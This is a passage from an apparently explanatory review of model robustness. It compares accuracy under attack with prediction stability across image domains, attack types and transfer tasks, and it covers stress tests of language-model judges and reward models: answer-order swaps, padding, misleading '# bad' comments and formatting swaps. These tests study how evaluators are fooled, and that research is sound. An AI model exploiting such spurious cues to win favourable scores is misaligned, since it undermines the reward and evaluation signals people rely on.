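| PACS | 91.2%, 79.9% | 88% | 72.3%, 58.0% | 80% |
| OfficeHome | 69.1%, 54.5% | 79% | 48.5%, 35.8% | 74% |
| VLCS | 78.6%, 63.0% | 80% | 69.4%, 52.8% | 76% |
| TerraIncognita | 69.8%, 58.6% | 84% | 25.3%, 5.5% | 22% |

On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, accuracy under attack fell by 10 to 22 percentage points in the new domain. Most of that loss came from images the network would have misclassified even without an attack, because the share of correct predictions that survived the attack fell by only 4 to 8 points. On TerraIncognita, which contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in different places, the network lost most of its stability as well as most of its accuracy.

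Standard networks had almost no accuracy under attack in any domain, so even the 5.5% on TerraIncognita is an improvement. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that the visual similarity of two domains did not predict how well robustness carried over between them. Certified robustness carried over to new domains too, including certificates for rotation, shifting and scaling.

### Retraining the last layer

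If the new domain also has new classes, developers have to retrain at least the last layer, which turns the network's representation into a score for each class. If they keep the rest of the network fixed, stability may carry over, because the change in the representation limits the change in the scores. Let r be the farthest an attack can move the representation, and let w be the length of the difference between two classes' weights in the last layer. The attack can change the gap between the two classes' scores by at most w · r. If r = 0.2 and w = 3 for every pair of classes, a class that leads every other by more than 0.6 still has the highest score after the attack.

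The guarantee also covers wrong predictions. It requires r to be small for images from the new domain, but adversarial training makes r small only for images like those in the training data. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) analyzes this kind of retraining theoretically.

Robustness also depends on the last layer, since the same fixed representation can support both stable and unstable classifiers. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) cites earlier work in which networks stayed robust after researchers retrained the last layer on ordinary images from a new domain. In the paper's own experiments, changing which features the last layer used could noticeably raise a robust network's ordinary accuracy, but its robustness fell by even more.

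Kopetzki, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2025), in *Evaluating the transferability of adversarial robustness to target domains*, compared 11 ways of training on the original domain and 3 ways of retraining on the new one. Some of these methods used Lipschitz constraints, which limit how far a network's output can move for a given change in its input. They found that robustness can carry over and that retraining had little effect on it. Robustness transferred effectively only when the method ensured it independently of the training data, which fits the argument about r.

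They attacked predictions and representations separately and found that representations were more robust. In their summary of the results, they call neither measure "relative" or "absolute". An attack meant to change a prediction fits the prediction-change definition, but researchers can also score it by label error. Shifman and Weiss's results for one-pixel shifts suggest the opposite ranking, because a photograph's nearest neighbour changed far more often than its predicted label. Any such comparison depends on how far a representation must move before the change counts as a failure.

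Higher accuracy under attack on a new task does not prove that robustness carried over. Suppose one network classifies 60% of ordinary images correctly, another classifies 70%, and 80% of each network's correct predictions survive an attack. The second network is more accurate under attack, at 56% against 48%, only because it was more accurate to begin with. In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 12 new tasks, attributed the improvement in robustness to higher ordinary accuracy, and rejected the earlier belief that robustness itself had transferred.

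### Other transformations

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects a network against others. They used 100 classes from ImageNet and 32 attacks, made up of five types at six or seven strengths each:

- L∞ limits how much any single pixel value can change.
- L2 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
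- L1 limits the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- JPEG limits the change in the numbers that JPEG compression uses to describe the image.
- Elastic attacks move pixels smoothly to nearby positions.

The researchers attacked each image to try to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, then measured label error on the attacked images. An attacker who would accept any wrong class could probably lower accuracy further.

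Robustness to elastic attacks carried over poorly. Training against strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy under strong elastic attacks but lowered it under every other type. Compared with training against L∞ attacks, training against L2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks but higher accuracy under all the others.

Robustness to different types of attack is difficult to compare because their strengths are in different units. If a network is more accurate under a weak L1 attack than under a strong elastic one, the difference may come from the strengths chosen. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a range of strengths for each type. Training against the weakest attack in the range should leave accuracy close to that of an ordinary network. The strongest should substantially lower accuracy even after adversarial training, or alter the images enough to confuse people.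 An image that confuses people may no longer have its original label, though, so errors on it are harder to interpret.

In a comparison of two networks under the same attack, the one with stronger elastic training does worse, so the evidence of harm does not depend on matching the strengths of different attack types.

Robustness to one attack may not even extend to other attacks of the same type. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that training CIFAR-10 networks against one L1 attack program protected them from that program but did not seem to help against other attacks.

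*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) shows that the measured robustness of an undefended MNIST network depends heavily on the attack program. The network's accuracy was 13.0%, 18.8% and 72.1% under three L1 programs, and 12.4% when each image faced whichever of the three was most damaging. A tester who used only the weakest program would have thought the network fairly robust. Accuracy averaged 7.0% across L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, but fell to zero when the attacker could choose among all of them.

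The same problem arises with changes that no attacker has optimised. In the sensitivity table above, networks trained on a different transformation were about as sensitive to the one being tested as networks trained on no transformations. Zaidi and colleagues likewise found that networks were generally accurate only under the transformation they had trained on. The exceptions were colour changes, which every network handled to some degree, and noise, which networks handled slightly better after training on blur. A similar question arises with language models, for instance whether a reward model, which scores answers, will withstand other changes of wording after being trained on paraphrases.

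Speicher and colleagues tested whether training on several transformations helps, using nested sets of one to eight. They retrained only the last layer for each new set of images. Accuracy stayed near 100% if the original training had included every transformation in the new images, even when it had also included others, but fell quickly if some were missing. For a developer who does not know which changes to expect, training on too many transformations seems safer than training on too few, provided that none of them removes information the task needs.

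### Accuracy on new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked whether adversarial training makes a network more useful for other tasks. They trained standard and robust networks on ImageNet, then adapted them to 12 other image classification tasks by retraining either only the last layer or the whole network. The table shows accuracy on the new task.

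| New task | Last layer: standard | Last layer: robust | Whole network: standard | Whole network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

When only the last layer was retrained, the robust networks were on average 5.2 percentage points more accurate. The two CIFAR tasks account for more than half of that advantage. Retraining the whole network reduced the average advantage to 0.8 points. The test images were unaltered, so these figures measure ordinary label error on the new tasks, not relative or absolute robustness.

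The result is surprising because earlier research had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better, and adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy. With one network design, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately. When they held the strength of adversarial training fixed and varied the network design, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did transfer better.

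The best strength differed greatly between tasks. Strength is measured by ε, the largest change, in L2 distance, that the network learns to withstand. The best values were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. For the other tasks, they were about ten times smaller. A developer would have to test to find the right value, as Salman and colleagues did.

They suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the differences between classes are. If two classes differ only in the brightness of one pixel, and by less than ε, a robust network has learned to ignore the only difference between them. By contrast, enlarging CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels per side turns each pixel into a block of about 49, which makes the L2 distance between two images roughly seven times larger. The classes are then far enough apart for a large ε to do no harm.

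To test this explanation, the researchers shrank the images in every task to CIFAR's size and then enlarged them again. Accuracy then depended on ε in almost the same way for all 12 tasks. They regard this as support rather than proof, because resolution only roughly indicates how fine the differences are.

Some evidence comes from outside photography. *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram* (2024) reports that, after fine-tuning on recordings from a second dataset, adversarially trained networks were better than normally trained ones at detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They also needed about a quarter of the data to reach similar performance. On a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, the adversarially trained networks scored 0.732 and the normally trained ones 0.685. But the paper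 gives the same two scores for a comparison with networks trained only on the second dataset, so it is unclear which comparison they describe.

Speicher and colleagues show that stability can harm a network's performance on a new task. They pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to name what each photograph showed, a task to which the pasted object was irrelevant. When they retrained the last layer to name which of ten objects had been pasted, accuracy was 15%, barely above chance. A network first trained on the plain photographs, which gave it no reason to ignore such objects, reached 56%.

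### Relative and absolute transferability

Salman and colleagues leave open why robust networks transfer well. In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attribute this to regularisation, which restricts what a network can learn, for example by penalising large weights. They argue that adversarial training can act as regularisation, and that regularisation helps on new tasks whether or not the network resists attacks.

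Their argument depends on the difference between absolute and relative transferability. Absolute transferability is how well a network does on the new task after retraining, which in their experiments means retraining only the last layer. Relative transferability compares this with how well it does on the original task. The theoretical definition uses the loss, a measure of error that training tries to minimise:

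relative transferability loss = (lowest loss on the new task after retraining the last layer) − (loss on the original task).

In the experiments, they use accuracy and compare each network with a standard one. If O and N are a network's accuracies on the original and new tasks, and O* and N* are those of the standard network, then

relative transferability = (N − O) − (N* − O*).

Suppose a standard network scores 95% on the original task and 60% on the new one, while a regularised network scores 80% and 55%. The regularised network's relative transferability is (55 − 80) − (60 − 95) = 10 percentage points. But its absolute transferability is 5 points lower than the standard network's, so the standard network is the better choice for the new task.

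Despite the similar names, neither measure is a form of relative or absolute robustness. Both require true labels, and neither compares a model's prediction on an input with its prediction on a transformed copy. Relative transferability is the standard network's source drop minus the other network's source drop, with both networks retrained for the new task.

Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the relative transferability loss. Each network that a training method could produce has a lowest loss on each of the two tasks that can be reached by retraining its last layer. The limit is the largest difference between these two losses across all such networks. Regularisation rules out some of these networks, so it cannot raise the limit. The transferability loss equals the limit for some new tasks but may be far below it for others, in which case lowering the limit need not lower the loss.

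They also analyse a simplified problem in which regularisation always improves relative robustness or leaves it unchanged. The correct output is always 3 on the original task and 1 on the new one, the loss is the distance from the correct output, and the model is not retrained. Regularisation limits the size of the output.

| Largest output allowed | Output | Loss on the original task | Loss on the new task | Relative loss |
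|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

A model that always outputs 0 is wrong on both tasks, yet it has the lowest possible relative loss here, just as a constant classifier has perfect relative robustness. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that good absolute transferability also requires a low loss on the original task, and that strong regularisation can raise that loss.

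They adapted networks from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. When they varied the size of the last layer's weights during the original training, relative transferability rose as accuracy under attack fell, with a correlation of about −0.9. Blurring the ImageNet training images also improved relative transferability to CIFAR-10, whose images have low resolution, but lowered accuracy under attack. Robustness is therefore not necessary for relative transferability.

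Part of the negative relationship may be arithmetic. When accuracy on the original task falls, accuracy under attack tends to fall too, because it cannot exceed original accuracy. Relative transferability tends to rise, because its formula subtracts original accuracy. Xu and colleagues say that strong penalties on the weights lowered robustness by harming performance on the original task. Absolute transferability does not have this problem, and they report that basic regularisation sometimes improved it over both standard and adversarial training. This is better evidence for their explanation, although other causes are possible because the improvement was not consistent.

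### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The same loss can look large or small depending on the measure. On TerraIncognita, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs from 86.7% to 71.6% in the original domains and from 44.1% to 27.5% in the new one. Accuracy in the new domain fell by 16.6 percentage points, but relative transferability fell by only 1.5 because accuracy in the original domains fell by nearly as much. Across the four datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy in the new domain by 5 to 17 points and relative transferability by 1 to 3.

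Both measures still show a loss, whereas Salman and colleagues found gains. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining, because Salman and colleagues allowed it and their own study did not. Adversarial training may produce a representation that is useful for a new task, but a network benefits only if someone fits a new last layer to that representation. Further retraining can then remove the advantage. Speicher and colleagues found that the benefit of learning the right invariances shrank as they fine-tuned the whole network on more data. Salman and colleagues found a much smaller average gain when they retrained every layer. Robust training should therefore help most when a developer has enough labelled data to fit a last layer but not enough to retrain the whole network well.

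*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua et al., 2024) compared six ways of fine-tuning and found that the starting weights of both the pretrained network and the new last layer were critical to robustness.

The result also depends on the new task. Xu and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 as the new task for ImageNet networks because Salman and colleagues had found the strongest positive link with robustness there. Results are less encouraging for tasks less similar to ImageNet. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) tested 39 image models on 19 new tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. No robustness measure predicted accuracy well on medical and satellite images, or on mostly artificial tasks about the layout of a scene. Plain ImageNet accuracy was the best predictor for the layout tasks.

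Their 23 measures score whether predictions are correct under corruptions and natural shifts. Some use the same worst-frame test on video as Taori and colleagues. This test extends the both-correct rate from two images to as many as 21.

Average robustness correlated with average accuracy on the new tasks (0.73). But accurate models tend to do well on everything, and ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the new tasks at least as well. When Djolonga and colleagues subtracted ImageNet accuracy from each model's robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12. Subtraction is a crude adjustment because it assumes that each extra point of ImageNet accuracy adds exactly one point of robustness. Even so, the result gives little evidence that these robustness measures add information about transfer beyond what ImageNet accuracy provides.

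Accounting for ImageNet accuracy has the opposite effect in Salman and colleagues' study. Robust networks transferred better even though they were less accurate on ImageNet, so comparing networks of equal accuracy would make their advantage larger. The two results are compatible because adversarial training raises robustness but lowers accuracy, while in the 39 models of Djolonga and colleagues the two mostly rose together. Robustness to attack and robustness to natural shifts are also different properties, so neither study's findings can be assumed to hold for the other kind of robustness.

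Most of this evidence comes from image networks that are small by current standards. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision* (Cagatan et al., 2025) points out that researchers usually test the robustness of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, only on the dataset used for pretraining. It lists these models' robustness on new tasks, such as finding and outlining objects, among the open questions.

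## What do the two measures show about language models?

Language models often change their answers when only the presentation of a question changes, and some of the answers that stay the same are wrong. The gap between the two measures tends to be small for accurate models and large for weak ones. In one test, models picked the better of two answers, then chose again with the answers in reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choice both times on 96.9% of items and was right both times on 95.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 80.9% and 61.0%.

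Developers use two kinds of model to compare answers. A reward model usually gives each answer a score, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that reads a question with two answers and picks the better one. Researchers use judges to compare AI systems without paying people to read every answer. For both kinds of model, the true label is the better answer, a label error is a preference for the worse one, and a flip is a change of preference. Random guessing is right half the time.

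### Swapping the order of two answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including the two above, in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They collected 2,092 questions with known answers from sources such as medical and law exams and school mathematics. For each correct answer, GPT-4o wrote an alternative with one planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition.

Each pair of answers has a plain version, from which GPT-4o made two others. For the polished version, it rewrote the answers in a more formal style. For the padded version, it expanded only the flawed answer to about twice its length and kept the error. The judges saw all three versions in both orders, so the order test covers 6,276 pairs of answers.

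A judge passes a robustness test only if it picks the correct answer both times, so the score is a both-correct rate. Li and colleagues chose this rule because they consider a consistently wrong judge no more usable than an unstable one, which is one side of the earlier dispute over consistently wrong models. They also report consistency, which is how often the judge's two answers match, whether or not they are correct. The table gives both measures for the order test.

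| Judge | Same choice in both orders | Right in both orders | Stably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 95.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 72.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 71.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 61.0% | 19.9% |

With two options, a judge that changes its choice is right exactly once, so its average accuracy is the both-correct rate plus half the flip rate. For GPT-4o-mini this is 61.0 + 19.1/2, or about 71%, for an average error of about 29%. Stably wrong items account for 19.9 of the 29 points, so a tester who looked only for flips would miss about two thirds of this judge's mistakes.

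Swapping the answers changes the correct letter, because the better answer moves from position A to position B. The test therefore compares the chosen answers rather than their letters, just as one would undo a rotation before comparing two predictions. A judge that always outputs "A" picks a different answer after the swap and scores zero on both measures, so a constant classifier no longer counts as robust. But a judge that always picks the longer answer would still be perfectly consistent.

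GPT-4o-mini seems to prefer longer answers, and swapping the order cannot disturb that preference because the padded answer is longer in either position. The model's average error on the plain pairs was about 14%, so at most 14% of them can be stably wrong. It passed the style test on 82.8% of items, so at most 17.2% of the polished pairs can be stably wrong. The share across all three versions is 19.9%, so at least 28% of the padded pairs must be stably wrong.

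Padding the pairs does disturb that preference. Between the plain and padded versions, GPT-4o-mini made the same choice on only 58.6% of items and was right both times on 51.0%. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 66.0% and 64.0%. Llama was consistently wrong on 11.7% of items when the order changed but only 2.0% when the length did, so its consistency was close to its both-correct rate in the length test. The error from measuring consistency without the true labels therefore depends on the transformation as well as the judge.

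The two measures rank the judges in the same order when the answers swap places, except that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tie in consistency. The rankings differ when the style changes. GPT-4o was about as consistent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the style test (95.5% and 95.1%), but it was right both times on 90.3% of items, compared with 93.7% for Sonnet.

All seven judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

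### The same judges on other test items

The both-correct rate also depends on how hard the items are. To check this, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions. The questions, correct answers and instructions stayed the same, and GPT-4o rated the errors in the two sets as about equally subtle.

Every judge did worse on the new items in every category the researchers compared, by 17.8 percentage points on average. On invented facts, the drop ranged from 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 40 for Llama-3.3-70B. The both-correct rate for swapped answers fell by 12.5 points for Sonnet, 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 34.2 for Llama.

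These falls could have occurred without the judges becoming more sensitive to order. If an error is harder to notice, a judge may prefer the flawed answer in both orders, which lowers the both-correct rate without adding flips. Measuring the judges' consistency on the new items would distinguish between the two explanations. The subtlety ratings also predicted difficulty poorly, since items with nearly equal ratings gave very different scores.

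The judges' ranking was more stable than their scores. For swapped answers, the rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The exception was missing conditions, where the correlation was only 0.25. The judges' scores on those items were close together, so small chance differences could change the ranking.

Results on other collections of questions follow a similar pattern. Across six benchmarks, the model rankings for swapped answers had an average correlation of 0.87. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the planted errors, was behind it on JudgeBench, whose items emphasise reasoning, mathematics and programming. Sonnet was right in both orders on 68.3% of those items, and Gemini on 86.8%.

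JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench, adds misleading features meant to exploit judges' biases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in both orders on 66.4% of items in JudgeBench but on about 16% in JudgeBench-Pro. A judge that picked at random each time would get 25%, so Haiku's choices on the harder version were systematically wrong, dependent on order, or both. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 15 points, to about 71%.

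### Reward models under 28 transformations

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* to test whether reward models keep their preferences when the text changes. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and altered its items with 28 transformations of three kinds:

- Controlled changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text.
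- Naturalistic changes imitate real noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back.
- Targeted changes apply to one subject, such as renaming the variables in Python code.

Some of the changes are deliberately misleading. One adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one. The comments don't affect what either program does, so the better program should still be preferred. The naturalistic changes aren't guaranteed to preserve the correct answer, so the earlier cautions about checking paraphrases apply to them.

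Wu and colleagues compare preferences instead of scores because a transformation may justify a different score. A response inside ten pairs of quotation marks is arguably worse than the same response without them. But if two responses both get the quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

They define robustness as keeping the same preference, which is relative robustness, but they report the drop in accuracy, which is a change in label error. For each transformation, they subtract a model's accuracy on the changed pairs from its accuracy on the same pairs before the change. They leave out items the transformation doesn't apply to and weight the rest equally in the average.

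A large drop in accuracy implies that many predictions flipped. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the better response always has its final answer in a box, and the worse response always has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. By the earlier inequality, its preference must have changed on between 22% and 32% of the items. The model had apparently relied on the format as well as the mathematics.

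The study tested ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Seven were classifier-type models, which score each response separately, and three were language models that see both responses and choose one. Both types lost accuracy, as did small and large models, and accuracy often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier-type model that was best on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. The original ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model will do best on altered text, although the count does not measure how large the reversals were, because a small change can cost a model first place when other models are nearly as accurate.

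Some transformations hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores a great deal. Wu and colleagues warn that such changes could make training unstable, since a language model in training learns from the scores themselves. The changes would not matter to someone who only needs to know which response is better.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Let s be the rating of a response in the training data, r the model's score for that response and r' its score for the paraphrase. Training minimises the average of

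(r − s)² + α(r − r')².

The first part penalises wrong scores. The second penalises any difference between the two scores, whether or not either is right, so it trains for relative robustness, like the second penalty in TRADES. The researchers set α to 10. For comparison, they trained another model that simply treated the paraphrases as extra examples with the same rating:

(r − s)² + (r' − s)².

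The two methods can favour different behaviour. Suppose the correct rating is 4. One model rates both the original and the paraphrase 3, so it is stable but wrong. Another rates the original 4 and the paraphrase 3, so it is right once but unstable. With α = 10, the first formula gives the stable model a penalty of 1 and the unstable model a penalty of 10, so it favours the stable model. The formula for extra examples gives them penalties of 2 and 1, so it favours the unstable model.

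The table compares the stability-trained model with a standard one. In each cell, the standard model comes first.

| Type of item | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after changes | Drop, all changes (points) | Drop, paraphrases only (points) | Drop, other changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% | 15.3, 7.9 | 5.0, 1.4 | 15.9, 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 57.7% | 16.6, 8.7 | 6.6, 6.4 | 17.1, 8.9 |
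| Safety | 84.6%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 73.1% | 9.2, 5.8 | 11.8, 3.9 | 9.1, 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 69.1% | 20.7, 15.8 | 4.9, 5.5 | 21.9, 16.6 |

The gain extended to transformations the model had not trained on. The drop from these transformations shrank by about half in both kinds of chat, about a third in safety and about a quarter in reasoning. In the image networks discussed earlier, by contrast, training on one transformation often gave little protection against others. Training on paraphrases as extra examples also helped, but less.

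The drop is smaller partly because the stability-trained model is less accurate on the original items. In difficult chat, it gained 3.6 points on changed items and lost 4.2 on originals, so the loss accounts for more than half of the improvement in the drop. In safety, it was less accurate than the standard model both before and after the changes, so its smaller drop does not help someone who needs correct preferences. Wu and colleagues say that a robustness measure needs a measure of quality beside it, and they use accuracy on the changed items. They suggest that safety did not improve because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

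It is also unclear why the training helped with other transformations. In difficult chat and reasoning, the drop from paraphrases hardly changed or grew slightly, while the drop from other changes shrank, so better handling of paraphrases can't fully explain the improvement there. The penalty may instead act as general regularisation, much as Xu, Zhang and colleagues argued for adversarially trained image networks.

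The stability-trained model was also more useful for choosing responses. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses in one test and chose training responses for a language model in another. The responses obtained using the stability-trained model won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using the standard one. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the training paraphrases, judged the comparisons. The researchers checked that a preference for longer responses did not explain the result, but using human judges would be a stronger test.

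### What Crome calls absolute robustness

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe another training method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their "absolute robustness" is a reward model's accuracy on transformed pairs, which matches the term's meaning here.

Crome reduces the risk of excessive invariance by training a reward model to respond to some changes as well as to ignore others. A language model first lists qualities that ought to affect the score, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites responses to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other training examples pair two responses with an unrelated question. Neither response answers it, so the reward model learns to treat them as tied, whatever their length or style.

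The researchers compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds responses taken from other questions. All three started from the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The table gives results for the version that compares two responses directly. The models trained on UltraFeedback, and its column shows accuracy on examples held back from training. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

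| Model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Transformed pairs | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% | 21.3 | 26.2% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 | 21.6% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% | 15.1 | 17.2% |

The paper states that Crome lost 19.78% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.54%. Its tables give nearly the same loss for RRM, 21.6%, but a smaller one for Crome, 17.2%. The tables average three training runs, so the stated figure for Crome may come from a single run or from another way of averaging. Crome has the smaller loss either way, but its lead over RRM is larger in the tables.

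Crome is 8.0 points more accurate than RRM on transformed pairs. It was already 5.3 points more accurate on RewardBench, before any transformation, and this earlier lead makes up about two thirds of its advantage in absolute robustness. The other 2.7 points come from a smaller drop in accuracy when the pairs are transformed.

As with domain shifts, the result depends on the reference point. If the reference is UltraFeedback, where Crome is slightly behind, the whole 8.0 points look like a gain in robustness. Srivastava and colleagues call this comparison "effective robustness", although unlike Taori and colleagues they do not fit a line to other models. Their comparison supports the claim that Crome learned preferences that carry over to new data. RewardBench is the better reference for measuring the effect of the transformations, because the transformed pairs came from it.

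If the original and transformed pairs matched one for one, the earlier inequality implies that Crome's flip rate is between 15% and 39%, and RRM's is between 18% and 53%. These ranges overlap, so the accuracies don't determine which model has the higher relative robustness.

The scores are also not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues. The original transformed data was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description, partly with different software. Their results cover 23 transformations, and Crome was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of them.

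### Rewording a question

*Measured or Real?* (2026) recorded which of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions each of 15 language models got right under 32 prompt configurations. The configurations differed in wording, the order of the answer options and the number of solved examples.

Two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2-0.5B, had almost the same average accuracy (61.0% and 61.3%). But across the configurations, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B varied by 26 percentage points, mostly because of the number of solved examples, while the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B varied by only 8 points, mostly because of the wording.

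A range of 8 points could suggest that the choice of prompt hardly matters to Qwen2-0.5B. The results for individual questions suggest otherwise. The study measures how reliably one configuration shows which questions are hard for a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let g be this reliability and A the average accuracy. If two configurations gave unrelated results, a question would be right under one and wrong under the other with probability 2A(1 − A). A reliability of g reduces this to about

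2(1 − g)A(1 − A).

For Qwen2-0.5B, g is 0.48, so about 25% of questions switch between right and wrong from one configuration to another. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, g is 0.36 and about 30% switch. These figures exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, so the flip rates are probably higher. As in the paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues, the answers that become right largely offset those that become wrong.

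Both models are tiny by current standards, but *Measured or Real?* also found low reliability across a larger number of models. No model's reliability exceeded 0.65 under a single configuration. Averaging the results over all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. A tester who wants to know which questions a model can answer should therefore use many versions of the prompt.

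### Being right every time

Current models do much better on easy questions, but their occasional mistakes add up when a task requires them to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), contains 544 text and image questions that people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models from leading companies.

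The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. This stricter score extends the both-correct rate to more than two answers. It requires true labels because close variants of a question can have different correct answers.

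The strict score depends on how a model's mistakes are spread as well as on how many there are, so the lower score does not mean that the models got worse at the variants. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. If all its mistakes fell on the same few questions, it would be right every time on 97% of the questions.

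The best models' mistakes were scattered. Given several attempts, these models could produce at least one correct answer in every family. By contrast, in most of its errors on the order test, GPT-4o-mini picked the same wrong answer both times. More attempts at the same question might help a model with scattered mistakes, if someone can tell which answer is right, but they would do little for a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

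The combined score covers both variants and repeated tries, so it does not separate the effect of changing the question from the effect of randomness. The difference between a model's best and strictest results across a family ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

The exam is also harder for models than a random sample of everyday questions would be, because the researchers looked for questions on which a leading model's failure would be surprising. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models had improved significantly on it over the previous six months. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

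## Can prediction change replace label error when there are no labels?

Prediction change can help rank models on unlabelled data from a new domain and pick out predictions that need checking, but it does not reliably estimate how often a model is wrong. It is attractive because measuring it requires no labels. A hospital that wants to use an X-ray model, for example, has plenty of scans from its own machines, but each true label takes a radiologist's time.

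Prediction change can replace label error if the model is wrong more often where its predictions are unstable, and if this relation stays about the same in the new domain. Suppose that a small alteration changes the model's predictions on 20% of inputs in the original domain. The model is wrong on 50% of those inputs and on 10% of the others, so its label error is 18%. In the new domain, the alteration changes 40% of predictions. If both error rates stay the same, label error there is 26%. If the error rate on inputs with stable predictions rises to 30%, label error is 38%, but the unlabelled data would look the same in both cases.

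### Neighbourhood invariance

Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, tested the idea on a large scale. They compute their measure as follows:

1. Apply 10 random transformations to a test input, and keep the original as an eleventh version.
2. Run the model on all 11 versions.
3. Find the label that the model gives most often, and record the share of versions that receive it.
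4. Average this share over all the test inputs.

If a model labels 8 versions of a photograph "cat" and 3 "dog", the photograph scores 8/11, or 0.73. This score is close to relative robustness, but it measures agreement with the most common prediction, which may differ from the prediction on the original. Ng and colleagues expect models with higher average scores to be more accurate, because a model that treats nearby inputs alike has learned a simpler rule.

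They tested 4,644 models on more than 100 combinations of training and test domain. The tasks were image classification, predicting the star rating of a product review, and language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). For comparison, they used a method that sets a confidence threshold on data from the original domain and predicts accuracy from the share of new predictions above that threshold.

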